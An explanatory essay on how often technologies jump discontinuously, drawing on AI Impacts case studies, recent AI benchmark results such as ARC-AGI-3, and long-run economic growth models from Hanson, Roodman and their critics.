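| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
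| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

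A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature.

Some of these events mattered little at the time. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The first telegraph cable failed after about a month, and it was so slow (98 words in 16 hours) that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Penicillin, by contrast, produced no discontinuity in American syphilis cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely, and the drug it replaced already worked fairly well, though it was much more unpleasant to take.

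### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. The average rate was one per trend per thousand years, but these discontinuities accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend.

The last two figures apply to different questions. A forecaster asking whether some measure will jump in the next ten years would start from about 1 percent. If the question is whether AI will reach a certain level of ability in one jump, whenever it gets there, 14 percent is the better starting point, because a single jump makes up so much progress.

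All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Suppose there are 1,000 trends and 40 of them contain a large jump. Jumps are memorable, so people suggest 20 of those 40 trends, along with 40 others that only seem abrupt. A third of the 60 suggested trends then contain a large jump, compared with 4 percent of all trends. The same bias raises the yearly rate and the share of progress. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as an upper bound, though a loose one, because it followed some trends for only part of their history and could have missed earlier jumps.

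The cases also come from a narrow range of measures. Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic. The 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, such as the real price of books, had none, although they were also the hardest to measure. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this pattern arises because people search hard for small improvements in measures they care a great deal about, and usually find plenty.

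### What a jump is worth depends on the trend

Engineers compare explosives by "relative effectiveness", the weight of TNT that matches one unit of weight of the explosive. The best figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years. In 1945 the "Fat Man" bomb raised it to about 4,500.

The effectiveness of explosives had risen from 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years. If it had kept rising in a straight line, by 0.0015 points a year, reaching 4,500 would have taken about 3 million years. If it had kept growing exponentially, doubling every 500 years, reaching 4,500 would have taken just over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years.

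AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also uses an exponential trend and gets about 7,000 years. The difference is mostly rounding. The series runs from gunpowder, around the year 800, to 1942, and the best chemical explosive was slightly less than twice as effective as TNT. Without gunpowder, AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years. Nuclear weapons are an enormous discontinuity in every version, but the number of years means little.

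How the *Great Eastern* is classified depends on the trend it is compared with. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used British warships, and the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of their exponential trend. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and heads for infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships could not have followed the curve indefinitely, and by many measures 40 years passed before anyone built a larger one. The same ambiguity would affect a measure of AI that was already speeding up. A researcher who extended it at a constant rate would mistake ordinary progress for a series of jumps.

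#### Nuclear weapons and cost

At first, atomic bombs cost more than TNT for the same explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $335 million to make and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton. With the cost of the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that developed the bomb) spread over the nine bombs built by 1946, the figure is about $111,000 per ton. TNT cost about $10,400 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price is from 1920 and excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

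*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per death of atomic bombs and firebombing. The two costs were about equal during World War II, even including the Manhattan Project, but by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

The cost figures only partly support some writers' conclusion that nuclear weapons were less of a break than they seem, because someone who tries enough measures will nearly always find a smooth one. Energy per unit of weight determined whether one aircraft could destroy a city, so generals had good reason to care about it whatever the price per ton. A forecaster needs to choose a measure by its consequences, before seeing which measures turned out smooth.

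### What caused the jumps

#### New physics

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms together. Fission splits the nucleus, which stores far more energy, and AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to that difference. Superconductors also involved a scientific surprise. Physicists thought their 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). A ceramic found in 1986 superconducted at around that limit, and YBa₂Cu₃O₇ did so above 90 kelvin the following year.

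#### Concentrated spending

Record-setting jumps in technology depend as much on what somebody was willing to pay for as on what engineers knew. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the steamship *Great Eastern* for a passenger trade to the Far East that never materialised. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired shells 42 kilometres into the air and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Such a gun may have been possible for years before anyone thought it worth building.

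*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that progress can also jump in a field that few people work on. Only a small share of the world's researchers worked on aircraft around 1900, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row before anyone else made one. Guns improved more gradually. The earliest were worse than crossbows, and many makers refined them over centuries. AI now resembles guns more than early aircraft, because thousands of researchers are competing on a product with obvious commercial value. Before anyone releases a given system, somebody else will probably have sold a slightly worse one.

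#### A threshold on another measure

Aircraft could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have kept that speed up across the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Designers steadily improved both speed and range over the next 16 years. All of the gains in speed entered the Atlantic record at once in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across about four times as fast as the best liner.

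Ballistic missiles made an even sharper jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it has to start fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees has an average ground speed of √(gR ÷ 2), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a crossing of 1,600 miles, this is about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series had averaged 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that made the crossing in the 1950s was bound to break the record by a huge margin.

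An observer could have predicted this jump from data on rockets, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic. The range of rockets was growing steadily, and the speed they would need to make the crossing was easy to calculate.

#### Chain reactions as a model for AI

Writers who expect a sudden leap in AI often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this analogy is about how a pile of uranium changes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material, not about how powerful the bombs were.

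When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits each one causes is k. If k is 0.99, one split leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.01, the reaction grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand steps. A tiny increase in k therefore has an enormous effect when it takes k past 1. In the analogous scenario for AI, systems improve AI research, and the improved systems improve it further. These improvements peter out unless the systems are above some level of ability.

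*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts that AI better than people at every kind of research would improve very quickly, but argues that this probably wouldn't begin suddenly, because AI that speeds up research a little should come before AI that speeds it up a lot. Nuclear chain reactions give this some support. If each split directly causes k more on average, and k is below 1, one split leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) splits in total, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If AI research worked the same way, people would see progress speed up well before k reached 1, provided k did not rise too quickly for anyone to react. Anyone predicting a sudden leap has to explain why k would go from near zero to above 1 in a single step.

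### Whether a jump leads to faster progress

Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of the 15 such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it. Some of the changes were very large:

| Measure | Progress per year before | Progress per year after |
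|---|---|---|
| Warmest superconductor | 0.41 kelvin | 5.7 kelvin |
| Flight speed record (from 1956) | 16 mph | 129 mph |
| Land speed record (from the first jet cars) | 1.8 mph | 164 mph |

Of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, 14 also had a discontinuity. But a forecaster who has just seen a discontinuity needs to know how often one leads to a sharp change of pace. Twenty trends had a discontinuity of some kind, and 14 of those also changed pace sharply. The share may be much lower for individual discontinuities, since those 20 trends had 88 between them.

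Whether faster progress follows a jump seems to depend on what caused the jump. Egyptian builders followed the Pyramid of Djoser with four taller ones in about a century, the last 146.5 metres high, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for decades. These jumps happened mostly because one patron was willing to pay for them. Jet engines and the new ceramics, like the spinning machines of the 1770s, were new methods that could still be improved in many ways. A jump in AI is therefore better evidence that faster progress will follow if it results from a new method than if it results only from a company spending ten times as much on one system.

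### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump in either equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The strength of the best chess program, measured by its results against other programs, rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, apart from a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, though this estimate is weak because the trend was just two years old. AlexNet's effect on the field was much larger than its lead in the contest, because it led many researchers to switch to neural networks.

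Ten years is a very demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no upper limit. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this training, the rate is 6 points a year.

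OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its o1 scored 142.7 in December. At 6 points a year, that gain would take about a year. It took three months, so the discontinuity is about nine months, though the margin of error on o1-mini's score is nearly as large as the gain. To count as even a moderate discontinuity at the current pace, a new model would have to beat the record by more than 140 points, ten times what the whole industry gains in a year. AI could therefore change a great deal in a few months without AI Impacts' method registering a jump.

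### A test that rose from under 1 percent to over 70

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent when the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026.

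The scores below use the standard setup, in which a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The first two are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores are from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The September score is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the last two in his newsletter.

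| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. The scores look like one, but a test with a ceiling can produce such a jump even when models improve steadily.

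#### How a ceiling creates a jump

Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical task improve tenfold every three months:

| Month | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 6 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 15 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The odds improve at the same rate throughout, but the score reaches only 9 percent in the first six months, rises to 91 percent in the next six, and then barely changes. Someone who saw only the scores would probably think researchers had made a breakthrough around month 6 and run out of ideas after month 12.

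Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If a game takes 20 correct moves in a row, a model that gets each move wrong 20 percent of the time will finish about 1 percent of its games. Halving the error rate raises this to 12 percent, halving it again to 36 percent, and a third halving to 60 percent.

ARC Prize also saw signs of a threshold like the one that aircraft crossed in 1919. It had expected AI models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. Instead, once a model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra, in a more favourable setup, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. Models may have been getting steadily better at working out rules for some time, with little effect on their scores until they could work out a whole game.

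#### How much of the rise was real

Converting the scores to odds removes much of the distortion from the ceiling. The odds rose about 100-fold between GPT-5.5 in the spring and Claude Opus 5 in late July, about fourfold from there to GPT-6 Astra, and 1.4-fold from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The rise from 30 to 63 percent is the largest in the table in percentage points, but in odds it was much smaller than the one before it. The ceiling cannot explain the 100-fold rise, which happened within a few months. The odds are only a rough guide because the scores measure efficiency as well as the share of games solved.

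Part of that early improvement may be specific to this test. The Decoder reported that independent tests of Claude Opus 5 suggested narrower gains elsewhere. It described training aimed at this kind of task as a plausible cause, though Anthropic had not explained the result.

The test setup also affects scores a great deal. The standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised long games instead of cutting off the oldest moves. On the public version of the test, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. With similar settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. A graph that mixed the two setups could show a jump in a month when nobody had released anything new.

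Once a model scores 99.9 percent, the test has almost no room to show further progress, so the next improvement will look like stagnation. Errors in a test can also lower the highest score that a model can get by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90 percent. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several popular tests, from 2 percent of one mathematics test to 42 percent of another.

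### Broader measures of AI progress

Scores on tests closer to real work rose more gradually over the same months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents could complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The odds of success nearly tripled, which is fast but much slower than the rise on ARC-AGI-3. In the company's task-level breakdown, results ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. An average over such different tasks tends to rise smoothly because they don't all become possible in the same month.

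An AI model can be close to trend on a broad index of capability and still be far ahead of its predecessor in a few dangerous skills. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. Google's internal capability index had been rising at a constant rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the same report describes a "significant step up" over earlier Gemini models in areas such as cyberattacks and biology.

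METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion after studying Anthropic from the inside. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Both findings may be right, since they concern different companies and indices. METR's estimate is harder to dismiss as a company's account of itself, but it has a wide range and covers only about a year.

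METR's work also shows that a jump can depend on which models a researcher counts. Progress in Anthropic's public models could be read as a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos, with the same rate before and after. Mowshowitz reports that when METR added models Anthropic had used internally but not released, the record looked instead like a lasting shift to a faster rate. Outsiders see only the models a company releases, so a long gap between releases can make steady progress look like a jump.

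On present evidence, AI has jumped abruptly on individual tests, while broader indices of AI progress have mostly changed pace. A change of pace can matter more than a jump. If a technology starts improving at twice its earlier rate, after a decade it will be ten years ahead of its old trend, which is as far ahead as a moderate discontinuity would have put it.

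## Growth over thousands of years and the case for another acceleration

The largest lasting changes of pace on record are in world output. It took centuries to double in the Middle Ages, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. Forecasters who expect explosive growth from AI often start from this history, but they disagree about its shape. The economist Robin Hanson divides it into a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. David Roodman, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, models it as a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

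### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so he relied on estimates of population. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so doubling food production mostly led to twice as many people. The economic historian Brad De Long had already built an output series on this principle. Hanson replaced its oldest figures with newer ones that drew on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points.

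He assumed that output in each period grew exponentially, by the same percentage every year, so that its doubling time stayed constant. Three such "modes" fitted the data with an average error of 1.7 percent:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

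Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming.

The late date of 2020 for industry follows from how Hanson joined the modes together. If x and y are the outputs of an old and a new mode, he set total output at (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The economy switches to the bigger mode suddenly when a is large and very gradually when a is near zero. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology. In his model, the industrial mode had therefore been speeding up the economy for a long time before it contributed more than the old one. This is also why world output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, rather than every 6.3.

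Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth about as much as an earlier transition did. World output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. He thought such a transition might happen within a century.

The predicted speed of the next mode depends heavily on the formula. Hanson also tried adding up four exponentials, which uses the same number of parameters and has an average error of 1.8 percent. In that version, the industrial mode doubles output every 15 years, and an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years covers the period from 1730 to 1903. The next mode's doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to 4 years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, but their predictions for the next mode differ by a factor of up to 160. Hanson also had only two transitions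 to learn from. He could count a third, from the growth of animal brains, but he acknowledges that this measures brain size rather than output. Maximum brain size doubled every 34 million years before humans existed.

Hanson's account suggests that a new mode should exist as a small sector, already growing at the new rate, long before it is big enough to affect the growth of the whole economy. For the industrial mode, his candidate for this early sector is science. The number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. But most fast-growing sectors never speed up the whole economy, because they slow down as they reach limits set by its size. Rapid growth in the AI industry is therefore only weak evidence that a new mode has begun.

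### Roodman's single process

Roodman's model makes the growth rate depend on how large the economy already is:

g = s × yᴮ

Here g is the growth rate, y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If B is above zero, growth is superexponential: the growth rate rises as output grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

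Any B above zero leads to infinite output in a finite time. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2ᴮ, so the next doubling takes only 1 ÷ 2ᴮ as long. With B = 0.5 that is 71 percent. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 707, then 500, 354, 250 and so on. Infinitely many doublings are still to come, but they shorten so quickly that all of them together take 707 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 2,400 years. A smaller B only postpones the date:

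| B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for all doublings after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 93% | 13,900 years |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2,400 years |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 years |

Roodman's estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55.

#### Random shocks and the forecast for 2047

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman added them as random shocks, using mathematics that financial economists use to price stock options. Shocks in his model have lasting effects because they change output, which affects later growth.

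In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) ran the fitted model repeatedly from 10,000 BCE. In one run output exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, so the model reproduces the overall shape of the record well. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, he estimated the median year of explosion as 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way.

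The current version of his technical paper, Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same median year. Roodman uses the result to challenge the conventional view that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as populations stop growing and poor countries finish catching up. He does not expect infinite output. In 2020 he pointed out that real innovations take time to spread, which is enough to prevent it, though output could still become enormous.

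The 16-year range reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the median year. Random shocks could move the actual date outside that range, and the equation could be wrong. One reason to doubt the equation is that the forecast does not match recent growth. Ignoring the shocks, 1 ÷ g falls by B every year in Roodman's equation, so output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (B × g) years. With B at 0.55, that would happen 28 years after 2019 only if the world economy was already growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It had grown about 3.7 percent a year since 2000. Starting from that rate moves the explosion to about 2069.

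The gap has not closed since 2019. If the world economy had followed a smooth curve from its actual output in 2019 to infinity in 2047, it would have grown nearly 70 percent by 2026. Growth of 3 percent a year adds up to only 23 percent over the same period.

#### Why theory allows acceleration

Roodman's equation has some support in economic theory. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Twice the workers with twice the equipment and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest. Each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. One more generation takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764.

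Output accelerates in this example because technology improves faster when people can invest more in it. Robert Solow's standard model of growth has no such acceleration because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman finds that assumption hard to believe over long periods, since richer societies spend more on research. He concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth.

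The same theory allows a collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that growing production uses up to the model, output first exploded and then crashed. He takes the infinities mainly as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, so output could shoot up, plunge, or do both in turn.

### How unusual the Industrial Revolution was

If growth has always followed one process, growth during the Industrial Revolution should fall within the normal range for that process. Roodman tested this by fitting his model to data up to 1700 and simulating later growth. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion in 1990 dollars, higher than in 95 percent of the simulations.

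That result alone would not rule out the model. Roodman's 2020 draft of *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* puts the chance of a deviation at least that large, in either direction, at about 10 percent. But output was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions again in 1870 and 1913, even after he refitted the model to include the earlier surge. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere in his 14 tests would be about 1 percent. In the last four tests, all since 1990, output was low relative to the model's predictions. Growth in the nineteenth century was therefore faster than a single process implies, and recent growth has been slower.

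AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* mentions a cruder check with a different result. On a graph of the doubling time of world output against its level, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. The two results are compatible because the graph shows whether growth was unusually fast for an economy of that size, whereas Roodman asked how likely the economy was, given its size in 1700, to become as large as it was by 1820. AI Impacts has not studied the question further and takes no position on it.

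### Garfinkel's objections

The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the argument for a single process in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* A "singularity" here is the point at which such a curve becomes infinite. He focused on the claim that the growth rate has been roughly proportional to output for most of history, and compared it with a simpler account in which the growth rate rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

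One of his objections is that the early data are too poor to show how growth changed. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Many of the population figures come from a reference work by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted, half-jokingly, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Small errors in such figures have large effects on estimated growth rates. Suppose a series puts world population at 4 million and then, 5,000 years later, at 5 million. If the true starting figure was 2 million, growth was four times as fast as the series implies, and if it was 6 million, the population shrank.

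Garfinkel also doubts that the curve fits the period before industry. A regression over the whole record mostly confirms that growth is faster now than it used to be, which nobody disputes. Archaeologists' estimates of early populations, based on radiocarbon dates, suggest that growth sped up at different times in different regions as people took up farming. Garfinkel thinks pre-industrial growth may have been irregular, with a rough upper limit, until a faster kind of growth replaced it.

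Roodman replied that this mostly counts against B = 1, the case in which the growth rate is exactly proportional to output. His own estimate of B is about 0.5, and output becomes infinite in the model whenever B is above zero. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. He also acknowledged that the data are so poor that it is unclear whether elaborate mathematics adds much to ordinary argument.

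He is right about the mathematics, but a step up in growth can easily produce a positive B too. Suppose the economy grew 0.1 percent a year for 5,000 years and has grown 3 percent a year ever since. Growth did not respond to output within either period, yet fitting one curve to the whole record would give a B well above zero, because output was larger in the fast period. To tell a step from a continuous process, researchers have to check whether growth rises with output *within* a period. The data from before 1700 are too weak for that, and growth has not risen in recent decades.

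In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that it matters less than it seems whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through distinct modes. Everyone agrees that growth has been much faster since industrialisation than in the farming era, and that the modern period has been much shorter. If growth accelerated continuously, it may accelerate again. If a new mode of growth emerged instead, a still faster one might follow. Roodman similarly noted that Hanson's model could be extended to include a further mode that arrives within days of the next one.

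Karnofsky's reply is a good answer to the claim that a step-like history rules out another acceleration, but it does not justify forecasting a date. In a continuous process, current output and the value of B determine roughly when growth becomes explosive. A history of separate steps contains only one or two events, which do not determine when another will come.

### The slowdown since about 1970

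World population grew faster than exponentially until about 1970, when its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The rate has since fallen by about half. Growth in world output also stopped accelerating, but it fell less than population growth did, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up with rich ones.

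Population may explain both the long acceleration and its end. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, assumes that new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easier ones. If each doubling of productivity makes the next improvement twice as hard, the number of people looking for improvements must double to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

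For most of history the economy supplied those extra people. More food allowed a larger population, a larger population had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Each round was faster than the last, so growth could be superexponential even though ideas were getting harder to find.

The loop broke when parents in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes instead of the number of potential inventors, and a steadily growing population could sustain steady growth at most. This fits the steady growth of output per person in the richest countries. In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate about AI and explosive growth, one participant observed that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each changed the material world but are hard to spot on a chart of American growth.

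Other research supports the assumption about ideas. A 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cited in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), suggests that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Research effort would then have to double every 13 years to maintain the same rate of progress, and no country's population grows that fast. Countries have made up the difference by moving a larger share of their people into research, which they cannot do forever.

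The population account does better than Roodman's single equation because it explains the slowdown that his model misses. Unlike his model, it implies that a large economy is not enough to bring back accelerating growth. Higher output must also lead to more new ideas, as it once did. AI systems that do research might restore that link, since a richer economy can build more of them. If they cannot, the account predicts slower growth as populations level off.

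Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of an AI-driven transformation, and in July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of one.

### Clancy's comparison with volatility

In July 2026, the economist Matt Clancy questioned whether even the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for explosive growth. British output per person grew 0.07 percent a year before the change and 1.02 percent after it. But growth in the earlier period also varied widely from year to year, and Clancy found that the rise was modest relative to the standard deviation of yearly growth. A rise of the same number of standard deviations today would take growth to about 2.8 percent a year.

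Other ways of measuring the same shift give very different results. If output per person in a rich country now grows 2 percent a year, an equal shift would have these effects:

| Measure of the British shift | Size of the shift | Growth after an equal shift today |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (Clancy) | modest | 2.8% |
| Percentage points | 0.95 | about 3% |
| Multiple of the earlier rate | 14.6-fold | about 29% |

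Yearly volatility is a poor standard for judging the size of a lasting change in growth. Harvests, epidemics and wars caused much of that volatility in early Britain, and one bad year has little effect on the average over a century. Suppose yearly growth had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each year's shock was independent. A rise of 0.95 points would be only a fifth of a standard deviation for a single year. But the average over 100 years would have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points (5 ÷ √100), so the same rise would be nearly two standard deviations over a century and nearly four over 400 years. Long-run averages would vary even less if good harvests tended to follow bad ones, because the shocks would partly cancel.

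Measuring the Industrial Revolution in standard deviations also makes its size depend on how much harvests varied. If British harvests had been half as variable, with the same inventions and the same long-run growth, the shift would have measured up to twice as large, and Clancy's method would predict a bigger effect from AI.

Volatility does affect how soon people can recognise a change in growth. With the numbers above, it would take about 110 years of data to distinguish a rise of 0.95 points from noise at two standard deviations. In a modern economy, a rise from 2 to 20 percent would be obvious within a year or two.

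Even without the yardstick, the 29 percent forecast is unreliable because it depends on a multiple calculated from a starting rate close to zero. If early British growth was 0.14 percent a year instead of 0.07, which is well within the uncertainty of medieval statistics, the multiple falls from 14.6 to 7.3 and the forecast to about 15 percent. The rise in percentage points would barely change, and using that rise instead gives nearly the same answer as Clancy's method. His conclusion therefore holds only if a major technology adds a fixed amount to growth rather than multiplying the existing rate. As with the climate model based on past industrial revolutions, British history alone is not enough to determine which is right.

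### Counting in centuries or in doublings

Karnofsky's two transitions in 10,000 years gave a rate of about 2 percent per century, but the rate can also be measured per doubling of world output. On Roodman's figures, output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, or 15.5 doublings in about 120 centuries. That period contains two accelerations, farming and industry, or only industry if farming was already under way by 10,000 BCE.

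The table gives the chance of another acceleration in the next hundred years, again assuming that accelerations occur at random at a constant rate. The figures for doublings also assume that output grows 3 percent a year until the next acceleration, or 4.3 doublings in a century.

| Unit of time | With one past acceleration | With two past accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 0.8% | 1.7% |
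| Doublings of output | 24% | 42% |

Measuring time differently changes the estimate by a factor of about 25 or more, even though the events are the same. The economy hardly grew for most of the period, so a forecaster who counts centuries gives those millennia nearly all the weight.

Hanson measures the length of each growth mode by how many times output doubles, and by that measure the next mode is nearly due or already late. In his preferred model, the industrial mode would have matched the number of doublings in the two earlier modes by 1976 and 1996. When he used the sum of four exponentials, his three sample dates for the next mode were 1963, 2032 and 2066. A simpler calculation from Roodman's figures gives similar results. World output doubled 6.6 times between 1820 and 2019. If it grows at 3 percent a year, it would reach the 7.6 doublings of the farming mode in about 2042 and the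 8.9 of the hunting mode in about 2072.

Hanson measures time in doublings of output because a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Factories need enough customers, for example, and specialised scientists need a society rich enough to support them. If that is the obstacle, one doubling brings the next mode equally close whether it takes a thousand years or, as today, about 20. If accelerations depend instead on outside events, such as the warmer climate that followed the last ice age, centuries are the better unit.

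Hanson also suggests that the number of chances to discover a new growth mode might be proportional to the size of the economy. This would give a third clock, which counts total output rather than doublings. Because the economy is now so large, the years since 2000 contain a big share of everything people have ever produced, and so a big share of the chances, but none of those chances has produced an acceleration so far. A forecaster using this clock would expect many chances in the coming decades but would also have to treat each one as less likely to succeed.

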